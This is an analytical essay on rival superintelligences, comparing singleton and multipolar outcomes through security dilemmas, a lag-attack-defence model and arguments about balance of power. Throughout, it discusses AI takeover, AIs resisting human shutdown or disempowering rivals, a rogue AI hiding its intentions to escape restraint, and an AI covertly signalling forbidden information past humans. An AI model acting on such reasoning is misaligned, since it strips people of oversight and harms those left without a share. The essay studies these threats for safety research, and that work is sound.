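# Rival superintelligences, security dilemmas and the stability of human-AI cooperation

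## What is at issue when superintelligences are rivals?

A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and research. Nobody has built one. Writers on the dangers of superintelligence have mostly imagined a single one so far ahead of every other machine and government that only its own aims matter. A smaller group of AI safety researchers, economists and international relations scholars has asked what would happen if several coexisted and had reason to fear each other, and whether that would be better or worse for humans.

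Suppose an AI, A, has become too capable for humans to switch off. Its aims have little to do with people, but it has promised that humans will keep the Earth and enough energy to live well on it, and it means to keep the promise. Then A learns of a second AI, B, on another continent. B is about as capable as A, is building factories and power plants as quickly as it can, and has promised humans nothing.

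On one view, this rivalry makes the humans safer. A prevents B from seizing everything, and B might gain from any people A mistreats. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even superintelligences with no concern for human welfare would limit what they took from people who could move their productive work to a rival. He calls this a "market for theft". The protection is modest because the AIs still take from people, and Thompson acknowledges that it fails if the AIs collude or one far surpasses the rest.

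The opposite view is that B's arrival frightens A, and that a frightened A is worse for humans than a secure one. A has to survive B to keep any promise, so it arms itself and claims resources before B can. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* concludes that even a benevolent AI may become a dangerous military one in this way. Its historical parallels include Soviet communism, which set out to improve workers' lives and ended up in a nuclear standoff. The parallels are loose, since ambitious people ran the Soviet Union and an AI's motives might be quite different, but they illustrate the paper's concern that preparing for a struggle crowds out its original purpose.

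Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what rival superintelligences can do to each other. Thompson supposes that a superintelligence can take at will from humans but not from another superintelligence, so a rival competes with it for human labour but never threatens its existence. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that AIs can defeat or destroy one another.

### The terms, applied to A and B

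A is a *cooperative AI*, meaning that it prefers a peaceful arrangement in which humans keep a share, whatever its other goals. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems would qualify if it preferred to prove them alongside a human civilisation. Being cooperative differs from being "aligned", which usually means having goals that match what the designers want. A's designers may have wanted something else, and an AI aligned with a conquering government need not be cooperative.

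The *human share* is whatever resources, territory or influence an arrangement leaves to people. It could be the surface of the Earth, or a vote on how the AIs use the Moon.

Without B, A might be a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its world. The agency could be a single mind, a world government, or a treaty among AIs that came with the means to stop any AI that broke it.

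With B present the world is *multipolar*: it contains several AIs of roughly comparable power, as it might if four laboratories finished their systems within weeks of one another. A multipolar world does not automatically have a *balance of power*, which is a state of affairs in which no party can dominate because the others would combine against it. Suppose B would like to seize the data centres of another AI, C, and holds back because it expects A to come to C's defence. Then the balance is working. (Writers on international relations also use the phrase more loosely, for the ranking of who is stronger than whom.)

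The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. If B could find a fatal flaw in A's software in an hour, and A needed a month to fix each one, attacking would be easy and waiting would be dangerous. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would favour attack or defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the competing opinions. Some analysts fear new biological weapons, or an AI that could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon replies that there are countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

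In a *security dilemma*, the steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz described it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), early in the atomic rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. When groups live side by side with no authority over them, each worries that another will attack or dominate it, and seeks more power to protect itself. That makes the others more insecure, so they prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on." The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) lists typical steps that states take, such as building armaments, putting forces on alert and forming new alliances, and describes the result as a spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off.

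In this account, conflict can arise even if everyone wants only safety. Suppose A copies itself into hardened bunkers so that B cannot destroy it in one blow. B sees that A could now survive retaliation, which is what an AI planning an attack would arrange beforehand, and starts building missiles. This gives A reason to fear B. Herz wrote of individuals as well as groups and thought the pattern was as old as human society. It requires several parties with no higher authority over them, but nothing in his description limits it to humans. A later scholar, Robert Jervis, worked out the conditions that determine whether the spiral starts and how fast it escalates.

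### Why a lone AI might find the human share cheap

If B did not exist, A could do as it liked with the humans, and the question would be how much A had to give up to be generous. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* examines this question for misaligned AIs that have already seized effectively all power. Apart from the violence of the takeover itself, the main danger to people is industrial growth. An AI that built as fast as it could might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials, which would kill everyone as a by-product. To avoid this, the AI would have to build somewhat more carefully and finish slightly later. It would probably lose well under a billionth of all the resources it could eventually reach, so even an AI that cared about people very faintly could be willing to spare them.

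It is less clear what such an AI would preserve. Keeping people alive in shelters takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and keeping only digital copies of their minds takes fewer still, so an AI with only a weak preference for preserving humanity might leave humans with something few of them would accept as a fair share.

People also disagree about whether the faint preference would exist. Redwood Research guesses that it is about 85 per cent likely, either because the AI itself would care a little or because some other powerful party would give it something in return for keeping humans alive. A commenter on the post guesses at most 10 to 15 per cent, partly because training an AI to care about humans in the right way, even slightly, would require most of alignment to have gone well, in which case there would have been no takeover. This disagreement matters a good deal for B, but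 not for A, since the case stipulates that A wants humans to have a share.

Redwood Research makes an exception to its own argument for rival AIs. Small amounts of goodwill would not be enough if several AIs were competing in a massive industrial race, could not coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by sparing humans. A month's delay would make everything happen a month later for a lone AI, but if A has a rival, B, then B can use that month to expand into territory that A would otherwise have had. If each AI's industry doubled every month, A would come out of a one-month pause at half B's size. The humans need as much land and energy as before, but giving it to them now weakens A's position against B.

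A cannot avoid this simply by having modest ambitions. If some of the AIs want to expand rapidly, they will, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

Whether A counts as alone also depends partly on what it expects. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a superintelligence with no present rival may still prepare for one that appears later, or for an alien AI that it meets in space. The online post *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions a nearer source of rivals, humans, who may build another AI if A leaves them free. One reply to the post is that an AI would gain almost no resources by killing people. That seems right, but it does not address the worry that those people could create a competitor.

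### AIs, humans and states as rivals

"Rivalry" covers several situations in this literature, and arguments often shift from one to another. Turchin and Denkenberger's list of an AI's possible enemies includes its own creators, nation states, other teams building AIs, and other AIs. The position of the humans whose share is in question differs with each of these opponents.

When AIs are rivals of other AIs, as A and B are, humans are bystanders or a prize. Both of the opposed predictions apply most directly to this case. B could come from the same laboratory as A. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2026) argues that AIs, much like humans, have reason to fear more capable AI systems, including those produced by their own self-improvement. If so, A might see its own successor as a rival. Turchin and Denkenberger think that even two AIs that are beneficial to humans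 could go to war with each other.

Rivalry between an AI and humanity is different because humans are a party to it and can act. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which humans could stop an AI only before it became superintelligent. Humans therefore fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects that they may try to shut it down while they can. Each side might have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, is more hopeful about AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. He argues that such an AI's choice depends on how much it expects from cooperation compared with conflict, and that a poor chance of winning also weakens its motive to fight.

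In this second situation, mutual checking can help humans only if another AI exists to do the checking. Mutual fear still applies in full, so a share large enough for humans to defend themselves is also large enough to worry the AI. The danger is limited in time, because an AI safely beyond human reach no longer has to fear humans directly, although it may still fear what they could build.

In the third situation, the rivals are states or companies that each direct an AI, so there are humans on every side. As long as the AIs obey, the issue is how much each group of humans gets. A balance of power can protect one country from another in the ordinary way, but fear does damage by making each side rush its AI and neglect safety. The rivals also share an interest, because no state gains if another loses control of its superintelligence. A and B have no such obvious common interest regarding the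 humans.

Scholars of international relations mostly come to the subject through this last kind of rivalry. Rendall and colleagues say their field has concentrated overwhelmingly on "narrow" AI, which works only within particular domains, and on how it affects the likelihood and nature of war. Their own paper names three dangers in a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. As in earlier arms races, a country may lose the race, or the race may set off a war. AI makes war harder to avoid in one respect, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a conflict believing they would win. The third danger, which is new, is that humans lose control of the AI altogether.

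Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race has begun. They find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and think that much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials. But they also warn that China may feel compelled to race if that talk becomes widely believed. A belief about what the other side is doing can therefore be enough to start Herz's circle.

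Rendall and colleagues then describe the loss of control in the terms of their field, where "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states. A state that won the race decisively could replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it headed. If the superintelligence escaped that state's control, the AI "might itself become the hierarch". In both versions, a single actor ends up in charge. The case of A and B ends differently: the states have lost control, no single AI has taken their place, and the anarchy continues among the AIs. Rendall and colleagues come closest to this case when they write that a successfully aligned AI may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. They cite earlier work for this point and do not develop it further.

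## Would there be one superintelligence or several?

Anarchy among the AIs can continue, as it does in the case of A and B, only if at least two of them survive their first encounter. The first superintelligence will have no equal for a while, and it has a motive to stop a second from developing and interfering with its plans. The outcome then depends largely on whether the second can protect itself in time.

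*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, presents a small model of this encounter. They would prefer several superintelligences because they tentatively think several would be safer for humans than one. Referees may never have examined the model, since the Center for AI Safety's profile page, *Simon Goldstein*, lists the draft without a journal but names one for another paper by the same pair. The model is still useful because it reduces a vague question to comparing a few lengths of time.

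### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Suppose B comes first and A second. Each begins with a "takeoff", which lasts from the moment the AI exists until it is acting freely on its own goals and is able to plan an attack or a defence. The model then has four durations:

- Takeoff time (TT) is the length of that first stage.
- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of B's takeoff to the start of A's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long B needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out an attack.
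- Defence time (DT) is how long A needs, once its own takeoff is over, to put a defence in place.

An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has no defence ready, and always fails against one that has. B's earliest possible attack comes TT + AT after the start of its takeoff. A's earliest possible defence comes LT + TT + DT after the same moment. B therefore becomes the only survivor if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which simplifies to **AT < LT + DT**.

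The length of takeoff does not affect whether B's attack or A's defence comes first, because both AIs go through a takeoff of the same length. If takeoff took five years instead of a week, the attack and the defence would both come later by the same amount.

This result is surprising, since writers on superintelligence have argued for years about whether takeoff would be fast or slow. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives an example in which the shape of the takeoff decides the outcome. A project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a "crossover point", and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. If it leads by six months, it finishes while its nearest competitor is still three months short of the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the takeoff makes no difference in their model, because B's success depends on whether A has completed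 a defence, not on how much cleverer B is.

This result looks more like a product of the assumptions than a discovery about superintelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of takeoff could matter again if B's chance of success depended on relative capability. The cancellation also requires equal takeoff times. If A's developers had accepted safety constraints that slowed its takeoff by a month, A's lag would grow by a month.

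Nobody knows the durations precisely, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one a mean and a spread (a normal distribution) and calculate the probability that B strikes in time. They do this for two cases. The draft gives no units, but days are a natural reading. The table counts them from the end of B's takeoff.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | B can strike | A has a defence | Probability that only B survives |
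|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | day 6 | day 63 | almost 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | day 30 | day 18 | about 0.003 |

In the first case, B strikes almost two months before A finishes its takeoff. B's average margin is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days. The standard deviations are 3 days for the lag and 1 day each for attack and defence, which combine to about 3.3 days, so A has no realistic chance of defending itself in time. In the second case, A has its defence ready an average of 12 days before B can strike. The combined standard deviation is about 4.4 days, so B would need to beat the average by nearly three standard deviations to strike before A's defence is ready.

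The probability changes quickly between these extremes. In the second case, increasing only the lag, from 15 days to 30, would raise B's chance of eliminating A from 0.3 per cent to about 75 per cent.

In another of their examples, B needs 100 days to attack, A lags B by 51 days, and A needs 50 days to build a defence, so B wins by a single day. If scarce resources make attack and defence both take half as long again, B needs 150 days but A is safe after 51 + 75 = 126, so both survive. If better hardware instead halved the original attack and defence times, B could strike on day 50 and A would be defenceless until day 76. The lag stays at 51 days because it depends on when the human laboratories finished. Other things equal, then, AIs that act faster make a singleton more likely.

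The model is very simple, with only two players. B always attacks, A always defends, and each knows which of them is ahead. They meet once, choose without seeing each other's choice, and cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rule out bargaining mainly because B could break any deal later. They relax several of the other assumptions.

Once B has a choice, it must weigh the values of victory (V), a failed attack (F) and leaving A alone (N). If p is B's estimate of its chance of success, it attacks when pV + (1 − p)F > N. Suppose victory is worth 100 to B and leaving A alone is worth 50. If a failed attack is worth 40, B will attack at any chance above one in six. If failure means a ruinous war worth 0, B needs better than even odds. If B would be no worse off after a failed attack than if it had left A alone, any chance of success is enough.

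An AI that is unsure whether it leads has more reason for caution. If it is actually the follower, its attack beats a leader that defends itself only if LT + AT < DT, and it has no defence of its own while it prepares the attack. Additional rivals also discourage attack, because B would have to divide its resources and win a separate race against each of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still expect the leader to attack when there are only two AIs and no heavy penalty for failure.

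### Turning a head start into dominance

The model treats the lag and the attack time as given, but in practice both depend on what B can do with its head start. B might start by improving itself. AI companies already use their systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought note in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

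How far ahead this puts B depends on the returns to self-improvement. If B's rate of improvement is proportional to its capability, B's capability grows exponentially, as will A's once it starts, and B stays ahead by a constant factor. If returns are weaker, A gradually closes the gap in relative terms. If they are stronger, B's growth rate keeps rising and A falls further behind.

Indirect evidence weakly suggests that efforts to improve AI have diminishing returns. Each further reduction of a fixed size in a language model's prediction error requires multiplying the computing power used. Training methods also seem to improve by a fairly steady percentage each year, even though the people and money devoted to improving them have grown quickly. But these observations come from humans improving AI. Computer chips are also a partial counterexample to diminishing returns, because their performance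 grew exponentially for decades without the same growth in research effort.

High returns would also help B little if each round of improvement were slow. Training a new large model commonly takes three to six months, so with a six-month lead, B would complete one or two rounds before A appeared. If each round took a week, it would complete 26. Developers can change the software around a model much faster than they can retrain it. An AI that learned new skills as it worked, as people do, might not need retraining at all, but it would still have to wait for chips and power plants.

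B then has to turn its intelligence into power over A, and some ways of doing this are much faster than others. If B could break into the computers used to train A, it might take days to delete A or introduce small faults that nobody noticed. Acquiring enough political influence to get A banned, or enough money to buy up the chips A needs, would probably take longer than any lead measured in months. Ordinary computer security therefore affects how many superintelligences there will be. Engineers who find and repair flaws in A's systems before its takeoff give A a head start on its defence, although the same repairs would also protect a dangerous AI from a benevolent one.

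Nuclear weapons may lengthen the attack time further. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a reason to doubt that a lead would bring dominance. Even an early superintelligence might find it very difficult to neutralise a rival state's nuclear weapons before the state noticed and intervened, partly because states can keep their command systems disconnected from outside networks. This would protect A only if some nuclear power were willing to treat an attack on A as an attack on itself, and a government that had already lost control of A might not be willing.

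B might not even need to attack. If being larger let it grow faster, it could eventually become far larger than A, unless A and others combined against it first. An AI could also pull ahead in space. If it could stop its rivals from launching probes, it would end up with almost all the resources anyone could reach, even if several AIs still divided the Earth between them.

### How close is the race now?

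Only the leads between present AI developers can be measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top position for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which used the same data.

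Those figures make the companies look closer than they are, because a company often breaks its own record. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 took the record from a Google model in April 2025. OpenAI also set the next three records, the last in October, so it led for almost six months while the top model changed three times. The margins can also be tiny. One of those records beat the previous one by less than half a point, when each score was uncertain by several points.

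The gaps are wider further behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months; its earlier estimate was three. The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, although the data are imperfect. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

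A four-month lag, which would make for a close race in business, is enormous in the Lag-Attack-Defence model if attacks take days. With a lag of about 120 days and a defence time of 3 days, A would survive only if B needed more than 123 days to attack. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for the lag between two takeoffs, and the leading American companies are often less than four months apart. But A would not survive even a lag of a few weeks if B could attack in six days.

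A race can also stop being close even if the lag stays the same. Suppose capability grows exponentially and B is four months ahead of A. If capability doubles once a year, B is about 1.3 times as capable as A. If it doubles every four months, B is twice as capable. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two weeks, B is about 400 times as capable. "Capability" is a loose quantity here, and nobody knows whether a factor of 400 would decide a conflict, but a four-month lead that hardly matters at today's pace could matter a great deal if progress sped up.

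The lag could also change. Followers may catch up partly by training their models on the output of better ones, and a leader can make this harder by keeping its best system to itself. Companies' resources also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If those rates lasted two more years, Anthropic's spending would rise by nearly 80 per cent relative to OpenAI's. They may well not last, and a follower whose spending grew faster would narrow the existing gap before opening a new one.

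For the humans whom A has promised a share, the number of superintelligences matters less than how equal they are and for how long. If B is 400 times as capable as A, the existence of a second AI may not protect them. If A and B are equal for three months and then B pulls ahead, the protection ends then. But A has reason to fear B and arm as soon as it thinks B might pull ahead, even if the two would have stayed level for centuries.

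## How could a balance of power among AIs protect humans?

Suppose several AIs are roughly equal in power and likely to stay so for a while. Each then has reason not to attack another, because the rest would combine against it. But this balance alone doesn't give any of them a reason to treat humans well, since humans are far weaker and the other AIs might not care what happened to them.

Writers who prefer several superintelligences to one have suggested five ways a balance of power among them could protect humans. Some of the AIs might share human values and take the humans' side. The AIs might want humans as allies, or need a system of law that covers humans too. Rivals might expose each other's misconduct, and several AIs might catch mistakes that a single one would miss.

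### Some of the AIs might be advocates

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar world mainly because of a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be advocates for humans, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think is probably better.

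Whether a balance of power among AIs protects humans better than a single AI depends on how many advocates humans need. The table gives the chances that humans are protected when there are ten AIs. With a single AI, the chance would be 10 per cent in every row.

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Independent chances | Shared training method |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 20% |
| At least three | 7% | 19% |
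| A majority (six or more) | 0.015% | 7.5% |
| All ten | one in ten billion | 0.02% |

In the middle column, the chance that all ten AIs are misaligned is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. The chance of at least one advocate is therefore about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single AI. But if humans need three advocates, ten AIs offer slightly worse odds than one, and if they need a majority, the odds are hundreds of times worse. As the number of AIs grows, it becomes nearly certain that some are aligned but that most are not.

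A single aligned AI might be enough to protect humans if defence is easy. If it could defend a tenth of the world's resources against the AIs that held the rest, it could support the whole human population from its own territory. Humans would need something closer to a majority on their side if the AIs decided jointly what to do with the Earth and the stronger coalition prevailed.

If attack is easy, a balance of power may not protect humans from even one hostile AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that secretly prepares a contagious and lethal virus. Friendly superintelligences might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing could take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime.

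The middle column also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Today's leading systems are trained using imitation of human answers and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Bengio and colleagues expect both methods to produce misaligned agents. If they are right, the same flaw could affect all ten AIs.

The last column gives one example. It assumes a one-in-five chance that the common method is basically sound, in which case each AI has an even chance of being aligned. Otherwise none of them is. Each AI still has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned overall, but the chance of at least one advocate falls from 65 to 20 per cent. The chance of a majority rises to 7.5 per cent, because successes now tend to occur together too. If the AIs were so similar that all ten succeeded or failed together, every row would show 10 per cent, and having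 ten AIs would be no better or worse than having one.

The thought experiment supports a multipolar world only if a few advocates are enough to protect humans and the AIs' training differs enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a "critical mass" of aligned AIs but don't say how large it must be. They also warn that persistent fighting among the AIs could kill human civilians, and concede that gambling once on a single AI might then be safer.

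A more optimistic version of the argument starts from a population of mostly well-behaved AIs that restrain the occasional bad one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expects something like this. The blogger quevivasbien, in *“Redundant” AI alignment*, models it. Each AI has a capability, drawn at random, and some chance of turning against human interests, which averages 5 per cent. The other AIs can stop it if their combined strength exceeds its capability. For M AIs working together, the combined strength is

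a × (sum of their capabilities) ÷ M^c.

The parameter c measures how much effort cooperation wastes, and a measures whether catching a rogue AI is easier or harder than escaping. The AIs cooperate perfectly at c = 0. At c = 1 or above, they gain nothing by cooperating, so the most capable AI can always escape, no matter how many AIs are added.

Suppose nine equal AIs try to stop a tenth, with c at 0.5, the middle of the range that quevivasbien considers. Their combined strength is three times that of one AI. But quevivasbien expects escape to be easier than capture, because a rogue AI can hide its intentions until it is ready. With a at 0.37, the median of the assumed values, the nine AIs' effective strength falls to only 1.1 times that of one AI. A rogue AI just over 10 per cent more capable than each of the others would escape.

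Allowing for uncertainty about all these quantities, quevivasbien is 95 per cent confident that with ten AIs the risk of catastrophe is at most 15 per cent. Under the same assumptions, the limit is almost the same for a single AI with nobody to restrain it, so having ten AIs adds little safety in the worse cases. With 200 AIs the limit falls to 1 per cent or less. This protection weakens over time if each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, because the gaps between the AIs then widen. Later, when the AIs are more unequal, a risk above 10 per cent is quite likely even with 200 of them. The model also leaves out the possibility that rogue AIs help one another.

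### Humans might be worth having as allies

An AI that cares nothing for humans could still want their support against a rival AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. If the two AIs were evenly matched, even a weak ally might decide the contest, so both would have a reason to offer humans good terms.

Human help could be very valuable to an AI at first. Bengio and colleagues note that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, an AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. People would run the power plants and chip factories, and their governments would control the armies. But an AI could obtain some of this help by deceiving people or bribing a few leaders, without giving humanity a share in return. Humans therefore gain bargaining power only from help they can withhold.

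The AI also has to consider what it could do with the land, energy and materials that humans use. For an AI with no concern for people, humans are worth having as allies only if **their help is worth more than the resources they occupy**. (If taking those resources would be expensive, that cost counts in the humans' favour.)

In an invented example, two rival AIs, A and B, each have a strength of 100 before counting human support, which adds 20 to whichever side has it. Humans currently support A. If A turned on them and took the resources they occupy, it would gain 5 but lose the 20 from their support, leaving it 15 weaker. If the humans then went over to B, B would be 20 stronger. That is a total shift of 35 against A, so A does much better by keeping the humans as allies.

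Now suppose both AIs become a hundred times as productive. Each has a strength of 10,000, and A could get 500 from the resources that used to be worth 5. Unaided human work still adds 20. A would now gain far more than it would lose by taking the resources. In this example, humans lose their protection much earlier, once the AIs are eight times as productive as at the start. This can happen even if the AIs remain rivals and do not become hostile.

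An even contest does not protect the humans either. If A and B are both at exactly 10,000, the humans' 20 could tip the outcome, but the 500 that A could get from the humans' resources would tip it more reliably.

People sometimes dismiss the idea of trade with superintelligence by saying that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the main obstacle to trading with ants is that humans cannot talk to them, a problem AIs and humans do not have. Ants could do valuable jobs, such as cleaning pipes, so she thinks it is broadly wrong to say that they have nothing to offer or that humans could simply take it if they did. This is a good reply to the claim that weak parties are never worth dealing with, but human labour may still be worth less to an AI than the land humans live on.

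The argument from comparative advantage has the same problem. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. *Welcome New Players*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, uses it to argue that more advanced AIs might still do better by cooperating with people. But the principle shows only that trading can be better than not trading. An AI might gain even more by taking people's resources and replacing them with something more productive. *Welcome New Players* also suggests strengthening humans, perhaps through neurotechnology or by merging people with AIs. That would help only if humans kept pace with AIs, which seems unlikely over the long run if AI hardware and software can improve much faster than a brain can.

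Bengio and colleagues think that humans can safely rely on a bargain only if they are part of the balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can have a stable peace because each can destroy the other. A self-preserving AI that still needed humans might likewise accept a mutually beneficial deal, but the deal would probably last only until the AI could take over. Predators and prey can coexist because predators need prey to eat, but Bengio and colleagues think an AI is more like an invasive species that displaces a native one, because companies are building AIs to do the things humans do.

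Their discussion concerns bargains between humans and AIs, but it also applies to contests among AIs. B can prevent A from conquering it without giving either AI a reason to keep a promise to humans. A third party can enforce such a promise, but only if it wants to, and humans become less able to motivate it as they become less useful.

### Humans might come under the AIs' own law

Humans who were no longer useful to AIs could still be safe if the AIs needed property and contract law among themselves and the same law protected people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, the economist Robin Hanson criticises what he considers an unhealthy obsession with the values of future robots. Humans already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with people who look, talk and act differently. Hanson thinks robots need only be similar enough to humans to use the same methods. In such a world,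 people who could no longer earn a living would be like retirees in a prosperous foreign country, who live on their savings and mainly need their neighbours not to rob them.

The AIs would need a reason to extend the law to people who could not defend themselves. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, finds one in the fear of being next. The state of Alaska holds about $1 trillion in private and local wealth, and the other 49 American states could amend the constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. One reason they do not is that nobody's property would feel secure afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. Guive thinks AIs would reason in the same way about robbing humans, provided that they owned property under the same law. (Salib and Simon Goldstein also propose economic rights for AIs as a way to keep peace, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*.)

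This mechanism does not require the AIs to like humans or gain anything from them directly. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might prefer to earn money and buy them if a revolution would be risky and ruin the economy.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting humans' property. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you would not conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. Similarly, two AIs could agree to leave each other's possessions alone without having to pretend that most of the Earth belonged to humans.

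Guive accepts that the argument fails if AIs can easily settle on a different rule. A single dominant AI would need no property law. Several AIs might limit property rights to AIs, or to any party with superhuman skill at making and keeping agreements. Guive thinks such a clean division is unlikely if many kinds of AI join the human economy over years, and puts the chance of a sudden software-driven leap in AI ability at only 5 to 10 per cent.

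Whether a balance of power protects humans seems to depend most on how many AIs there are and how much they differ. If there are only two, the boundary between AIs and humans is obvious, and neither AI has much reason to fear that it will move. If there are thousands with widely varying abilities, the less capable ones have a selfish reason to defend human property, because a rule that permits robbing the weak might later apply to them. But if humans are far behind even the weakest AI, the AIs can adopt a rule that clearly permits robbing only humans. *Welcome New Players* adds that the expectation of voluntary dealing can break down if one party grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger. The protection is therefore weakest when there are two or three giant AIs.

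*If Anyone Builds It* also imagines a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. The humans who live there would end up in charge despite the law. This is a convincing objection to any plan for humans to own most of an economy run by superintelligences. It is weaker against a plan for humans to own a small share, since the AIs would gain less by taking that share.

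Humans could also lose out under a legal system that worked perfectly, because AIs could outbid them for land and electricity without stealing anything. Owners of data centres might become very rich, while people who had only their labour to sell could lose everything.

### Rivals might expose one another

The novelist and futurist David Brin (2023) argues that humans will not be able to keep up with superintelligences well enough to supervise them, but other superintelligences will. He proposes having them compete to expose each other's faults, perhaps rewarding them with extra memory and computing power. He argues that humans have restrained their own elites in a similar way, through competition in markets, democracy, science, courts and sport. He repeated the argument in January 2026, describing reciprocal competition as the only method that had ever tamed human predators. A writer for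 the Foresight Institute traces the idea to Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

Brin's proposal requires AIs to be separate individuals. A thousand copies of one program, all working for one company, would have no reason to report each other. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he therefore proposes giving each AI a verifiable identity and an address in the physical world, so that others can tell which AI did what and hold it responsible.

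*Welcome New Players* draws a similar lesson from the United States constitution, which limits each official's powers and sets institutions against each other. This makes government slower, but the constitution's designers thought that was worth accepting to make tyranny less likely. They did not have to assume that officials would be good, and the designers of an AI system might not have to assume that AIs would be either.

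*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, compares this arrangement to a city of sociopaths that a few children nominally govern. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. In Brin's scheme the treasure is computing power, which can reward informers only while the AIs cannot seize it or agree among themselves to share it.

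Even before that point, humans would have trouble judging the reports. *Welcome New Players* describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had negative inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. It answered a question about investing with a remark about clouds on the horizon, which a second AI correctly read as a warning but people would see only as a comment about the weather. Rewarding AIs for reporting rivals would also reward them for inventing offences, unless somebody could check the reports. If B accused A of sending such messages to C, humans might need another AI to tell them whether the accusation was true.

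The comparison to constitutional checks and balances also depends on enforcement. A court can punish an official because police and soldiers will carry out its orders. Exposing an AI's mistreatment of humans does little to protect them unless someone is willing and able to stop it. Humans could do this themselves while they control the AI's power supply. Once they lose that control, they would need another AI to step in, either because it cared about humans or because it needed the law to cover them.

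### Several systems might correct each other's errors

A superintelligence could do great harm through an honest mistake, and if there were only one, it would have no equal to point the mistake out. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which also presents the Foresight Institute's funding priorities, argues that putting one organisation in charge of AI creates a single point of failure. Outside users have often found faults in AI models that the developer's own testers missed, and a lone organisation would probably spend less on testing than many competitors combined. It might also fix its own values permanently, with nobody left to show that they were wrong.

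The technologist Ramez Naam draws on history to argue for what he calls a "Plural" world over a "Singleton". He expects accidents and misuse in a plural world, but says that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want a single AI. A reader of his essay objects that diversity is not always good, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an example.

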